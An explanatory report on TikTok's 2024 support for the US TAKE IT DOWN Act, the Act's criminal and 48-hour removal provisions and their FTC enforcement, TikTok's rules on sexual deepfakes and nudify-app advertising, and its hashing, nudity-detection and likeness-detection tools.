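# TikTok's Support for the TAKE IT DOWN Act and Its Rules on Sexual Deepfakes

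## The TAKE IT DOWN Act and TikTok's endorsement

The Chinese company ByteDance created the video-sharing app TikTok, and a mostly American-owned joint venture has run it in the United States since January 2026. In July 2024, TikTok told two US senators that it supported their bill against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Congress enacted a successor to that bill in 2025 as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which has required platforms to remove such images on request since May 2026. The value of TikTok's endorsement as evidence depends partly on what the Act requires of companies like TikTok.

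Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of an identifiable person, real or fabricated, shared without that person's consent. A sexual deepfake is an image or video made or altered with AI to show a real person nude or in a sexual act. The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) uses the term "digital forgery", which only partly overlaps with "sexual deepfake". A digital forgery can be made with any software or technical means, including ordinary photo editing, but it must be indistinguishable from a genuine picture of the person "when viewed as a whole by a reasonable person". A cartoon or a clumsy collage therefore does not qualify. A convincing fake with a caption admitting that it is AI-made is a harder case, because it is unclear from the text whether "as a whole" includes the caption.

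### The crimes

Section 2 of the Act is criminal law and applies to whoever publishes the image. To convict someone of knowingly publishing a digital forgery of an adult online, prosecutors must prove that the person shown did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting what the image depicts. They must also prove that the content is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused psychological, financial or reputational harm. For a genuine image, instead of proving lack of consent, prosecutors must prove that the publisher knew or should have known that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the picture was taken or obtained. Agreeing to pose for a picture, or sending it to a partner, does not count as agreeing to its publication.

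These conditions do not apply when the person shown is under 18. The publisher need only have intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire.

The maximum sentence for publication is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish is also a crime if the aim is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. Threats involving real images carry the same maximum sentences as publication, while threats involving digital forgeries carry up to 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a minor. The Congressional Research Service counted seven offences in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal analysis for members of Congress. It also noted that Congress did not define "publish", so a court might decide that sending an image to one person by direct message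 does not qualify.

Making a sexual deepfake is not one of the Act's seven offences. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a critical post on the legal scholar Eric Goldman's blog, describes the law as criminalising creation too, but its text covers only people who publish or threaten to publish. This matters for nudify apps, which use AI to undress or sexualise a person in an uploaded photo. Someone who runs a photo of an adult colleague through such an app and keeps the result private commits no offence under this Act. The Act also has no provision on advertising the app.

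### Removal on request

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces Section 3, which applies to "covered platforms". These are websites and apps that serve the public and either primarily provide a forum for user uploads or host NCII as a regular part of their business. Congress excluded broadband providers, email, and sites whose operators choose most of the content themselves. The law firm Reed Smith, in *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down*, asked whether a social network could argue that it exists "primarily" to earn advertising revenue. That argument seems unlikely to work for TikTok. The FTC's guidance for businesses lists social media and video sharing among the services that the Act covers, and TikTok described itself to the senators as a "video-sharing entertainment platform".

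The person in the image, or someone they authorise, can request its removal in writing. The request must include a physical or electronic signature, enough information for the platform to find the image, and contact details. It must also include a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any facts that help the platform confirm this. The statute does not require an identity document or a sworn oath. People without an account have the same protection, according to the FTC's guidance.

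Once a platform receives a valid request, it must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period, it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "any known identical copies". A cropped or mirrored copy may not count as identical, and the Act does not expressly require platforms to block the same file if someone uploads it again later. The FTC treats blocking re-uploads as good practice and asks platforms to consider hashing, which computes a short code from an image so that a system can recognise copies without holding the file.

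It is unclear whether the Act's removal duty covers fakes. Congress named "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately in the criminal provisions, but mentioned only intimate visual depictions in the removal rules. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a court could infer from this that platforms need not remove forgeries. But the Act also defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, so the more natural reading seems to be that platforms must remove forgeries too. The FTC has adopted this reading and tells platforms that the Act covers images created or altered with AI, but courts do not have to agree.

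The Act treats a platform's failure to reasonably comply as a violation of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices, which exposes the platform to civil penalties. The Act gives victims no express right to sue, as the National Association of Attorneys General noted in *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, so they depend on the FTC to enforce it. A platform facing an FTC case might invoke Section 230, the federal provision that shields online services from many claims over what their users post. Congress did not specify how the two laws interact.

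### From bill to enforcement

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, unveiled the bill on 18 June 2024, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was his partner on it. The bill, S. 4569, did not become law, but its successor in the next Congress, S. 146, passed the Senate on 13 February 2025 and the House on 28 April. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The criminal provisions took effect immediately, and platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up their removal process.

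FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to a group of large technology companies eight days before that deadline, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Puts Tech Companies on Alert for Nonconsensual Images Law* (2026). The FTC (2026) named 15 of them, including TikTok, Meta, Alphabet, Snapchat, X and Reddit. The letters reminded the companies of their duties and did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. In the template for the letters, the FTC (2026) put the possible penalty at $53,088 per violation but did not explain how it would count violations if a platform failed to remove ten copies of one video in time. Ferguson also asked platforms to give each request a tracking number and to tell people when they had removed an image or why they had not.

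When the deadline came, the FTC (2026) announced that it had begun enforcing the Act and opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or provide no way to submit them. On the same day, four of the Act's backers in Congress, including Cruz and Klobuchar, sent the agency a letter requesting a briefing on how it was handling complaints, what resources it had for investigations, and what compliance problems it was seeing (Rep. Salazar's office, 2026).

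A day later, the FTC (2026) sent the first warnings about apparent violations to 12 much smaller companies that offer nudify tools. The alleged violation was the sites' apparent lack of a process for victims to request removal, not the offering of the tools itself. The FTC also noted in its template letter that the letter was not a formal finding that the company had broken the law.

Four months later, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), dated 23 September, the FTC was still asking people to report platforms that had left their requests unanswered for 48 hours. None of these publications announces a lawsuit or a penalty against TikTok or any other platform. That is weak evidence of good behaviour, since the agency may have undisclosed investigations.

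### What TikTok told the senators

TikTok endorsed S. 4569 in a one-page letter to Cruz and Klobuchar on 30 July 2024, six weeks after Cruz unveiled the bill. Beckerman (2024), then the company's head of public policy for the Americas, expressed "strong support" for the bill and named AI-generated NCII among the problems it should address. He mainly argued that AI tools had created "a critical need" for "a uniform federal standard", so that victims would have reasonable ways to get realistic fakes removed.

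States had spent the previous decade passing their own laws on the subject, so a single standard has obvious appeal for a company that operates in every state. The Act does not fully provide one, because nothing in it displaces state law and its criminal section expressly leaves other relevant laws in force.

Beckerman said less about TikTok's own conduct. He wrote that TikTok "prohibits content that violates our Community Guidelines", regardless of how it was made. The Community Guidelines are TikTok's rules for what users may post, so this is nearly a tautology, but it does commit the company to treating AI fakes like other content. He also wrote that TikTok had "already implemented rigorous measures" to detect NCII and prevent its spread. The only one he identified was a partnership with StopNCII, a free UK-run service that lets adults create hashes of their intimate images and shares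 them with platforms.

The StopNCII partnership is the most concrete part of the letter. Outsiders can verify that it exists, and it goes further than the Act requires, since the FTC only recommends hash matching. But Beckerman did not say when the partnership began, how many matches or removals it had produced, or what its error rate was. He set no target for how quickly TikTok would act on a victim's report and did not mention the 48-hour limit. He also did not mention advertising or nudify apps, so the letter contains no promise about either. The only future action he offered was to work with the senators on passing the bill.

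He wrote the letter in the summer of 2024, while TikTok was fighting a law that required ByteDance to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. TikTok therefore had reason to want support in the Senate. Nothing in the letter connects the two matters, and TikTok may well have supported the bill on its merits.

### What an endorsement is worth

TikTok was one of many supporters of the Act. According to a House caucus press release cited by the Congressional Research Service, more than 120 companies and organisations backed it, including Meta, Google and the US Chamber of Commerce. When nearly every large platform backs a bill, that support does little to distinguish platforms that handle NCII well from those that handle it badly. Refusing to back the Act would have been more informative, but it would also have damaged a platform's reputation, given the bill's subject.

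Some endorsements are more substantive than others. After the removal rules took effect, Meta's head of women's safety, Cindy Southworth, told the news outlet Indicator, for *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, that Meta continued to support the Act and had "already been compliant for several months". Although this is Meta's own account, it is a claim about conduct under the Act's requirements, and a regulator or journalist could show it to be false. Beckerman's letter came too early to make such a claim, and it concerned a bill that Congress later replaced.

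Maurine Molak, co-founder of the David's Legacy Foundation, also endorsed the bill, but she was more critical of the platforms' record than TikTok was. In a set of endorsements published by the Senate Commerce Committee, she wrote that social media companies had had "the ability and time to address this issue" and had "fallen short".

The letter is good evidence of TikTok's public position in July 2024 and of one partnership. It may also constrain the company slightly, because a platform that asked for a federal removal standard will find it awkward to argue later that one is unworkable. The letter contains no information about how many intimate images stayed up on TikTok or for how long.

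### The case against the Act, and the replies

The post on Goldman's blog called industry support for the act "shortsighted" and argued that the removal system could reach content beyond NCII.

Critics expect the Act to lead platforms to take down lawful material. A platform that leaves an unlawful image up risks a penalty of $53,088, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith is safe from liability, provided the circumstances made it look like unlawful publication. With 48 hours to decide and perhaps thousands of requests in the queue, the safer choice in a doubtful case is to remove the image. Critics also object that the Act gives the user who posted the material no way to challenge the decision. False requests make the problem worse, and the Act does not penalize them. Someone could report a video that an adult posted willingly, or a picture they simply find embarrassing.

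In response to the free-speech objection, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) argued in a memo that the Act serves a compelling government interest, is "narrowly tailored", and regulates speech with little or no expressive value. This argument is strong for the criminal section. The highest courts of six states have upheld similar laws against free-speech challenges, and Congress copied several features those laws share, such as the exception for matters of public concern.

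The argument is weaker for the removal rules, which draw most of the criticism. Section 3 does not repeat the exceptions for matters of public concern and for what a person voluntarily exposed in public. It applies to any intimate depiction that someone published without consent. The state laws that courts upheld had no comparable removal system, so those rulings are of limited help.

The supporters' better reply on this point is that removal must be fast. Molak wrote that "every minute" an image circulates adds to damage that may be irreversible, and a full hearing for the person who posted it would take much longer than that. Platforms can also refuse some requests. Only a valid request triggers the duty to remove an image, and the standard is reasonable compliance. The FTC also asks platforms to explain why they have not removed an image, which implies that they will sometimes refuse.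 It will be hard to tell whether they refuse often enough, because the Act does not require them to publish how many requests they receive, grant or reject.

Another criticism is that the Act requires too little. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* argued that platforms should go beyond the minimum by letting victims file a request without creating an account or interacting with the image again, connecting them with helplines and legal aid, and protecting consensual content while removing the rest. Otherwise, a company might treat the 48-hour rule as its entire responsibility. For somebody like Molak, who thought platforms had fallen short when left to themselves, an enforceable minimum was still an improvement. The two views are compatible, and together they suggest that compliance with the Act, even if TikTok could demonstrate it, would be a modest standard for judging the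 company.

### The new operator

TikTok's US operation has been restructured since the company endorsed the bill. On 22 January 2026, according to Forrester's *TikTok Seals The Deal With New US Joint Venture*, ByteDance and a new entity called TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC completed a deal for the US service. The investment firms MGX and Silver Lake and the software company Oracle together hold about 45 per cent, and ByteDance keeps just under 20 per cent. The joint venture says it has authority over trust and safety policies and content moderation in the US, which would include decisions about NCII.

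Fortune (2026) reported that Adam Presser, the venture's chief executive, was previously TikTok's head of operations and trust and safety, so he knows the systems that Beckerman described. The joint venture is not known to have publicly repeated the 2024 endorsement or taken its own position on the Act, though it must follow the removal rules either way.

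## What TikTok's written rules forbid

TikTok bans far more sexual material than the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires it to remove. The Act's removal rules depend on whether the person shown consented, whereas TikTok prohibits nearly all nudity, even with consent. TikTok also has policies, separate from its Community Guidelines, for content that businesses pay to promote.

### The version in force

The current Community Guidelines took effect on 24 September 2026. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' policies and compares successive versions by machine, recorded changes only to the rules on regulated goods, a category that includes alcohol and gambling. According to TikTok's summary, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*, its AI rules call for clear labels on realistic depictions of people or scenes and ban AI content that "misleads about matters of public importance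 or that harms individuals". The previous version of the guidelines had almost the same summary.

TikTok may still have changed its detailed rules, including the lists of banned content, without ConductAtlas recording it. ConductAtlas logged a ban on "providing access to" regulated goods as new in September 2026, but the detailed rules had contained that phrase for a year. Its comparison therefore seems to cover only an overview page, which gives each topic a few sentences.

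The best guide to those lists is the previous version, which took effect on 13 September 2025. The US joint venture attached that version to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which it filed with California's attorney general on 1 April.

US users appear to have the same Community Guidelines as everyone else. TikTok wrote separate US terms when the joint venture took over in January 2026, but the Community Guidelines are not among the seven kinds of revised document listed in Duong and Naidu's *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations* (2026). In TikTok's letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, the US company also linked to TikTok's general policy pages. One of those links is the address TikTok gave for its September 2026 guidelines in a banner recorded by Too Long Didn't Read's log of policy changes, *Community Guidelines*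 (2026).

The same web address can show different text in different countries. Even where the wording is identical, TikTok could make different decisions, because it reserves the right to apply its rules on nudity and other mature themes differently by region.

### Sexual images of real people

TikTok calls NCII "image-based sexual abuse", which it defined in its 2025 text as making, keeping or sharing an intimate picture of a person without their consent. The picture may be "real or edited". A sexual purpose is typical but not required, since TikTok wrote "especially for sexual purposes". The definition includes pictures apparently taken with consent but shared without it. Users may not show, promote or engage in such abuse. Sharing graphic imagery of it is a severe violation, and TikTok can ban an account for one severe violation.

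This definition is wider than the Act's list of crimes because it includes creating an image. The difference may not matter much in practice, since TikTok is unlikely to learn of a fake that someone makes elsewhere and keeps on their own phone.

The section on AI has two further bans that apply to sexual deepfakes. The first forbids "using the likeness of private figures without consent". A likeness is any recognisable image, video or audio representation of a person, and private figures are everyone under 18 and any adult without a significant public role. The second forbids "sexualized, fetishized, or victimizing depictions". It has no exception for public figures, so it protects celebrities too. It also does not mention consent, so read literally, it would stop an adult from posting a sexualised AI video of themselves.

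TikTok separately prohibits nudity and sexual activity, "including digital or illustrated images, like manga". It makes limited exceptions for documentaries, sex education, fiction and art. A moderator can therefore usually remove a nude video without finding out whether it is genuine or whether the person agreed to it. Consent matters more for the penalty, since ordinary nudity is not on TikTok's list of severe violations.

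TikTok defines sextortion as a threat to release someone's nude or sexual images against their will, "usually to demand money, sex, or more explicit content". The word "usually" means a threat can count even without a demand. The definition also does not require the images to be genuine, so it seems to include threats to share fakes.

TikTok's rules on sexual content are strictest when it involves minors. TikTok's definition of child sexual abuse material includes AI-generated images and "anything that sexualizes or fetishizes a young person's body". A screenshot or clip from such material breaks the rules even if it shows no nudity. TikTok also bans images, real or fake, of minors wearing only underwear. It reports youth sexual abuse and exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports.

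One clause bans accounts that focus on AI images of young people in clothing suited to adults, or with sexualised poses or facial expressions. Because it applies to whole accounts instead of single posts, it could help with an account whose pictures look borderline individually but have an obvious purpose together.

### Why a label does not help

TikTok requires users to label realistic AI content, but a label does not make a banned video acceptable. Labels address deception by letting viewers know that an event did not happen. But a woman whose colleague posts a fake nude video of her is exposed and humiliated even if every viewer knows it is fake.

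TikTok asks for disclosure "when content isn't harmful but could be confusing", so the AI label is for videos that are otherwise allowed. TikTok also wrote in *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* that it never allows nudity, sexual abuse or child sexual abuse material, whether or not someone used AI to make it.

On this point TikTok's rules are clearer than the Act, which leaves the legal effect of such a label uncertain.

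### What changed between 2024 and 2025

TikTok endorsed the bill while an earlier version of its guidelines was in force. In AI rules released that April, TikTok (2024) barred content containing "the likeness of young people", even with consent, and likenesses of private adults used without their permission.

The 2025 revision kept the protection for private adults but seems to have loosened the rule for minors. The AI section now treats people under 18 as private figures, whose likeness may not be used "without consent". A parent who used AI to put their child in a cartoon birthday video would have broken the 2024 rule, but probably not the 2025 one. TikTok did not specify in the AI section who can consent for a child. The change makes little difference to sexual deepfakes of minors, which other clauses ban regardless of consent.

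TikTok's definitions of abuse mostly became wider. Its 2024 safety rules limited image-based sexual abuse to images created or distributed "for a sexual purpose" (TikTok, 2024). Someone who posted an ex-partner's pictures purely for revenge could have argued that the rule did not cover them. The later phrase "especially for sexual purposes" makes that argument much harder. TikTok also dropped the requirement that AI-generated child sexual abuse material be "highly realistic-appearing", so the definition now includes crude or stylised images.

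TikTok also narrowed its definition of image-based sexual abuse in one respect in 2025. The 2024 definition included giving instructions on how to create or access such images, and the 2025 definition leaves that phrase out. The older wording more directly covered videos that teach viewers to use a nudify app. Such videos probably still break the rules, because TikTok still forbids promoting image-based sexual abuse and the definition now includes creating the images.

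Press accounts of the revision differed. BusinessGhana's *TikTok's new guidelines add subtle changes* (2025) described much of it as rewriting for clarity, with a small change to the AI content that TikTok permits. MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation* reported that TikTok had expanded its definition of malicious AI content. BusinessGhana's description seems more accurate for sexual deepfakes of adults, because a realistic fake nude of a private person broke the rules both before and after the revision, and most of the changes affect less typical cases.

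### Rules for advertisers and searches

TikTok checks both what an ad shows and what it sells. According to its guidance on messaging ads, one policy prohibits adult material in ads and another prohibits whole categories of product. TikTok's *Ad Policy Handbook* lists "Adult Sexual Products, Services and Entertainment" among the categories it bans worldwide.

TikTok's most specific rule is an advertising ban on any service whose output is for "sexual pleasure or sexual intention purposes", with "AI Nudify Apps" as the example. *TikTok ran ads for AI apps that let users undress strangers* (O'Reilly, Business Insider, 2026) quotes this rule and reports that TikTok also prohibits sexually explicit or suggestive ads. The rules for ordinary posts are less strict. TikTok allows some suggestive videos of adults, but hides them from under-18s and keeps them out of its main recommendation feed. Its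 advertising policies also cover branded content, so a business cannot avoid them by paying a creator to promote its app.

TikTok's *Misleading and false content* (2025) forbids advertisers from misusing a public figure's likeness without permission, "particularly in misleading contexts". For private figures, TikTok promises to remove a likeness used without permission when it becomes aware of the use. This is weaker than checking for permission before the ad runs, and it probably relies on the person finding the ad. Advertisers must also label ads that AI has significantly altered, and they may not use blurred suggestive images or implied sexual content to attract clicks.

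The consent rule protects people shown in the ad, but not people whose photos customers later upload to the app. The ban on nudify services matters more for the people in those photos.

In 2023 TikTok also blocked searches for "undress", according to a Time report that O'Reilly cited. TikTok says in its California filing that it can block or redirect searches that have become "overwhelmingly associated" with content that breaks its rules. "Undress" has innocent uses, so the block suggests that TikTok saw a strong link between the word and nudify tools. Blocking one word makes such content harder to find but does not remove it, and people can search for other terms.

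### Four cases

A realistic nude fake of a private person is the easiest case. It fits the Act's definition of a digital forgery, though a conviction would also require proof of harm or intent to harm, among other things. TikTok's rules on nudity, image-based sexual abuse and AI likenesses all forbid it, without requiring proof of harm. The only awkward wording is "real or edited", which doesn't strictly describe a picture that AI generates from scratch, but the AI rules cover such pictures.

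It is harder to tell whether a suggestive but clothed fake of a celebrity is forbidden. The Act probably does not apply, because it only covers digital forgeries that are intimate images, and a clothed pose is neither nudity nor a sexual act. TikTok's rule on private figures does not apply to celebrities. That leaves TikTok's ban on "sexualized" AI depictions, but the AI section does not define "sexualized".

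Elsewhere in the guidelines, TikTok uses "sexualized framing" for videos that focus on clothed intimate body parts, and it allows adults to appear in them with restrictions. If "sexualized" has the same meaning in the AI section, TikTok permits a genuine video of a singer dancing suggestively but bans an AI fake of the same dance. This distinction is sensible because the singer chose to make only the genuine video. The ban on sexual harassment also protects public figures, which supports this reading.

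But TikTok allows AI content that is "humor or art, such as a spoof, meme, or TikTok dance", so a user could claim the fake is a joke. Moderators may have more detailed instructions for such cases, since TikTok (2025) said it had improved their guidance and training as it strengthened the guidelines. Removal seems likely but not certain based on the public wording alone.

An obviously cartoonish sexual image of a real person is not a digital forgery under the Act, but TikTok could still remove it. TikTok's ban on nudity and sexual activity includes illustrated images, and its definition of AI-generated content includes cartoons. The user would not need to label the image, because the labelling rule applies only to realistic content.

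The rules are less clear about art and satire. TikTok makes limited exceptions to its nudity rule for fiction and art, and its harassment rules permit both unless someone uses them "to target or harm a real individual". A crude sexual drawing of a classmate would break the harassment rules. A political cartoonist's nude caricature of a president might be allowed, but the AI section's ban on sexualised depictions would count against it if the cartoonist had used AI.

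The Act has no provision on advertising, so it does not cover an ad for a photo app that never mentions nudity. TikTok's ban on suggestive ads does not cover the ad either if it only shows a holiday snapshot and promises better photos. TikTok's ban on nudify services does apply if the app is meant for undressing people, because that rule concerns the product rather than the wording of the ad.

The rule is less clear about general photo editors that can also undress people. The phrase "sexual intention purposes" could refer to what the developer built the app to do, what customers use it for, or anything it can do. Under the broadest reading, TikTok would have to reject many ordinary AI image tools with weak safeguards, while under the narrowest, a developer could escape the rule by describing the app as a general editor.

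TikTok's other advertising rules help somewhat. Ads must match the advertiser's website, so TikTok could reject an ad about holiday photos if the site offers to undress women. If the site doesn't mention undressing either, TikTok would have to test the app to find out what it does. TikTok also restricts before-and-after comparisons, though it may allow them with evidence or a clear disclaimer.

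## How TikTok detects and removes intimate images

TikTok learns of an intimate image when an upload matches a file on a shared list, when its software detects nudity, or when somebody reports the post. In his letter to the senators, Beckerman named only StopNCII, which depends on matching. Matching works well on pictures that victims have already listed, but it hardly works on new fakes, so TikTok has to catch most sexual deepfakes in other ways.

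### From a victim's phone to TikTok's moderators

Meta and the UK charity SWGfL developed StopNCII, according to the service's *FAQ*. Someone who fears that an intimate picture will spread selects the file on their own device, which computes a hash of the picture and sends only the hash. They don't have to give a name or an email address. They keep a case number and a PIN, which they can use later to check whether a platform has blocked the picture. Because of this privacy, StopNCII can't replace a lost PIN, and without the PIN the person can't withdraw the hash.

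StopNCII stores the hash in a bank and shares it with its partner platforms, which compare uploads with it. Platforms seem to review a match before removing it. One answer in the *FAQ* implies that removal is automatic, but others describe a review, and accounts from the charity SWGfL support them. When TikTok joined in December 2022, SWGfL's *New Industry Partners Join StopNCII.org* explained that matches go to the platform's moderators, and that a confirmed intimate image would be removed and blocked across all partners. Two years later, SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect Over 1,000,000 Images Online* said only that a partner would address an image that broke its own policy, "for example" by removing it. Each partner therefore decides what to do with a match. That decision should usually be easy for TikTok, because it bans nearly all nudity.

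### Why a near-copy matches and a new fake does not

StopNCII uses PDQ or PhotoDNA to hash photos and MD5 to hash videos. PDQ and PhotoDNA are perceptual hashes, which depend on how a picture looks, so slightly different copies get similar codes. To compare two pictures, a computer counts the positions where their codes differ and treats them as the same picture if the count is at or below a chosen threshold.

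Suppose a hash has 16 bits and a platform sets the threshold at three. This example is invented, and real hashes are much longer.

| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Fake nude that the victim hashed | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | 0 |
| The same fake, saved at lower quality | 1011 0110 1110 0100 | 2 |
| A newly generated fake of the same woman | 0110 1011 0101 1101 | 9 |

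The lower-quality copy matches, but the new fake does not, because the hash reflects how the picture is arranged, not who is in it. The new fake differs in nine of 16 bits, close to the roughly half expected for two unrelated pictures.

Raising the threshold to nine would catch the new fake. But if the bits of unrelated pictures match or differ like coin flips, it would also flag about 77 per cent of all other uploads. Even a threshold of three would flag about one unrelated picture in 100, which is one reason real hashes need to be longer.

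MD5 has no such tolerance. Changing a single bit of a video file produces a completely different code, so someone can escape the match by trimming a second from the video or saving it in another format. This is a serious weakness on a video app. The *FAQ* suggests that people also hash a few screenshots of the video, but that only helps if the platform compares individual video frames with the photo hashes. In its California filing, TikTok describes software that finds "highly similar versions" of banned content and picks out suspicious frames for moderators, but does not connect either function to StopNCII.

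### What the list leaves out

A victim needs a copy of an image to hash it. Victims of sexual deepfakes may not have one, since a woman may hear that colleagues are sharing a fake nude of her without ever seeing the file. A friend who has the file cannot submit a hash for her, because StopNCII accepts hashes only from the person shown. The Act, by contrast, lets an authorised person request removal on the victim's behalf.

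StopNCII accepts deepfakes if they are nude or semi-nude. But each new fake needs its own hash, and a cropped or filtered version of an old one may need a new hash too. Someone with a nudify app can make new images faster than a victim can find and hash them. The service also does not cover encrypted messages, where much of the sharing may happen.

Meta may be able to reduce the burden on victims. In SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025), Meta's head of women's safety said the company would soon use StopNCII to share hashes of intimate images it had removed from its own apps. Other partners could then block an image the victim never had a copy of, as long as Meta had found it first.

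The service held about 40,000 hashes from 12,000 cases when TikTok joined, over one million by November 2024, and two million from more than 785,000 cases at its fourth anniversary in late 2025. By then it listed 17 partner services, including TikTok, X, Snap and Reddit. Bumble, which joined at the same time as TikTok, was no longer listed.

These totals count the images people wanted to protect, but not how many of the hashes ever matched an upload on TikTok or anywhere else. For the 2024 anniversary, Reddit told SWGfL that it regularly copied the hashes into its own database and scanned live traffic for matches. TikTok said for the same occasion that it was proud to "continue partnering" with the service. TikTok may do everything Reddit does, but its statement is much harder to check.

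### Catching images that nobody has listed

TikTok's own software reviews posts before they appear. It examines images, audio, titles, descriptions and keywords, and automatically removes a post if it finds a violation with high confidence. TikTok gives nudity as an example of a clear-cut case. TikTok sends less certain cases to moderators, and may send them a video again once it gets many views.

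This is probably a better defence than StopNCII against a new sexual deepfake, because a system that recognises nudity can stop the third picture in the table the first time someone uploads it. Under TikTok's rules, nudity alone is usually reason enough to remove a picture. A site that allows consensual pornography would also have to establish which nude pictures were consensual, and software cannot do that from the image alone.

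The approach is weaker for images at the edge of the rules. The software may not distinguish a fake of a classmate posed suggestively in a bikini from an ordinary holiday video, even though the fake is abusive because she never posed for it. TikTok also reads Content Credentials, metadata that some AI tools attach to their output, and uses them to label AI videos. They would help here only if the tool had attached them and nobody had stripped them out, and a nudify app has little reason to attach them.

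### Asking TikTok to remove an image

People can report a post in the app or through an online form. TikTok told California that it has forms for cyberbullying and sexual abuse, and that people who use them can ask for updates by text message or email. People with an account can track their reports in the app's Safety Center. TikTok does not tell a post's author who reported it.

TikTok filed this description seven weeks before the Act's removal rules took effect, and it covers the second half of 2025. It therefore shows the reporting system TikTok already had, not how TikTok now handles requests under the Act. If a victim only taps "report" on a video and chooses a reason, that would probably not count as a valid request under the Act, and so would not start the 48-hour clock.

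TikTok's process partly addresses the critics' objections about appeals and false requests. When TikTok removes a post, it notifies the user, gives a reason and generally allows an appeal. Its US terms also forbid unfounded reports and notices, but that rule is probably a weak safeguard because TikTok's obvious sanction is to close an account, and people can request removal without having one.

Nobody appears to have independently tested how quickly TikTok acts on requests to remove intimate images. Such a test would be hard to run because researchers cannot upload a real victim's picture. If a volunteer posted their own, TikTok's software might delete it before anyone could file a request, and the volunteer would have to falsely claim that it was posted without their consent. It would be more practical for a helpline, with victims' permission, to record when TikTok received each real request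 and when the image came down.

### Pictures of people under 18

StopNCII does not accept pictures of anyone who was under 18 when they were taken, even if the person is now an adult. It directs people with such pictures to Take It Down, a free hashing service from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Despite its name, the service is separate from the Act and from the FTC's complaint website.

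TikTok has more tools for child sexual abuse material than for intimate images of adults. It checks uploads against lists of known child sexual abuse images from NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity. It also uses matching and detection software from Microsoft, YouTube and Google, and says these tools help it find "known, new, or suspected" material. That could include a new AI fake of a child. TikTok's description does not make clear whether the NCMEC lists include the hashes that young people submit through Take It Down.

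On 22 September 2026, the US joint venture announced that it had joined Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share warning signs of child sexual exploitation. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *TikTok commits to expanded child protection initiatives* that Lantern has 38 member companies, including Meta, Google, Discord and Snap. According to Tech Coalition's *Announcing Lantern*, a company that finds a violation on its own platform acts on it, reports any crime, and adds signals such as web addresses or keywords to Lantern. Other companies can then search their own platforms for those signals and review any matches under their own policies.

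Lantern should help most against people who move between apps, for example by meeting children on one and trading pictures on another. It seems less useful against a teenager who makes a deepfake of a classmate and posts it straight to TikTok, since no other company would have a signal to share.

The joint venture also promised to send NCMEC more data and give it $2 million, partly to modernise the CyberTipline, which receives reports of child exploitation. The promise followed some pressure from Congress. In a reply to Senator Grassley, TikTok (2026) wrote that it planned several improvements to its NCMEC reports within 60 days, and that its investigators might add detailed location data in the most serious cases. Better reports help police identify offenders and protect children, but they do not help adult victims or make TikTok faster at finding or removing images.

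### Searching for a face

TikTok has one system designed to find new fakes of a particular person, a "likeness detection" tool that it was testing with creators by mid-July 2026 (Priyadarshini, 2026, *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*). At the time, TikTok did not disclose how many creators were taking part or when others could join, Dragomir reported for Net Influencer.

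After that test, TikTok announced a global launch on 20 November for politicians and accounts with large followings, and is introducing the tool gradually, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). Kitson explained in *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (2026) that users first prove their identity through an outside verification service. They then receive alerts about suspicious videos or accounts and can report them to TikTok's safety staff.

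This avoids the main weakness of hashing, because the person does not need to have a copy of the fake or even know it exists. But most victims of sexual deepfakes are not politicians or influencers, and the launch does not cover ordinary users such as office workers or students with few followers. YouTube has already opened its equivalent to all adult users, so the restriction does not seem technically necessary. Privacy may be a reason to expand slowly, since YouTube asks for a government ID and a video selfie.

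TikTok presented likeness detection mainly as protection against election disinformation, and its value against sexual images is uncertain. The nudity software should already stop many explicit fakes, so likeness detection could help more with clothed but sexualised ones, which that software may miss. An alert leads to removal only if the person reports the video and TikTok's staff agree. TikTok may have fewer of these staff in future, because it said in 2025 that better technology would let it cut moderation jobs.

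TikTok launched a second tool at the same time that lets anyone upload a file and check it for the invisible watermarks and metadata that ByteDance's apps add. A victim could use it to show that a picture came from CapCut, for instance. The tool cannot identify the output of other companies' software, so a negative result would not mean that a picture is genuine.

### What the removal figures count

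TikTok removed about 188.3 million videos worldwide between April and June 2026, or 0.4 per cent of all videos published, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). It removed 99.5 per cent of them before any user reported them and 92.7 per cent within 24 hours of posting, but almost 14 million stayed up for more than a day. TikTok also restored 6.3 million videos after appeals, about one for every 30 it removed, so its systems also take down a good deal of permitted material.

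The joint venture publishes separate US reports, and its second, from October 2026, covers the same three months. *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) highlighted the removal of 14.6 million fake accounts and 781.4 million fake followers, and the blocking of 64.8 million spam accounts, which have little to do with intimate images.

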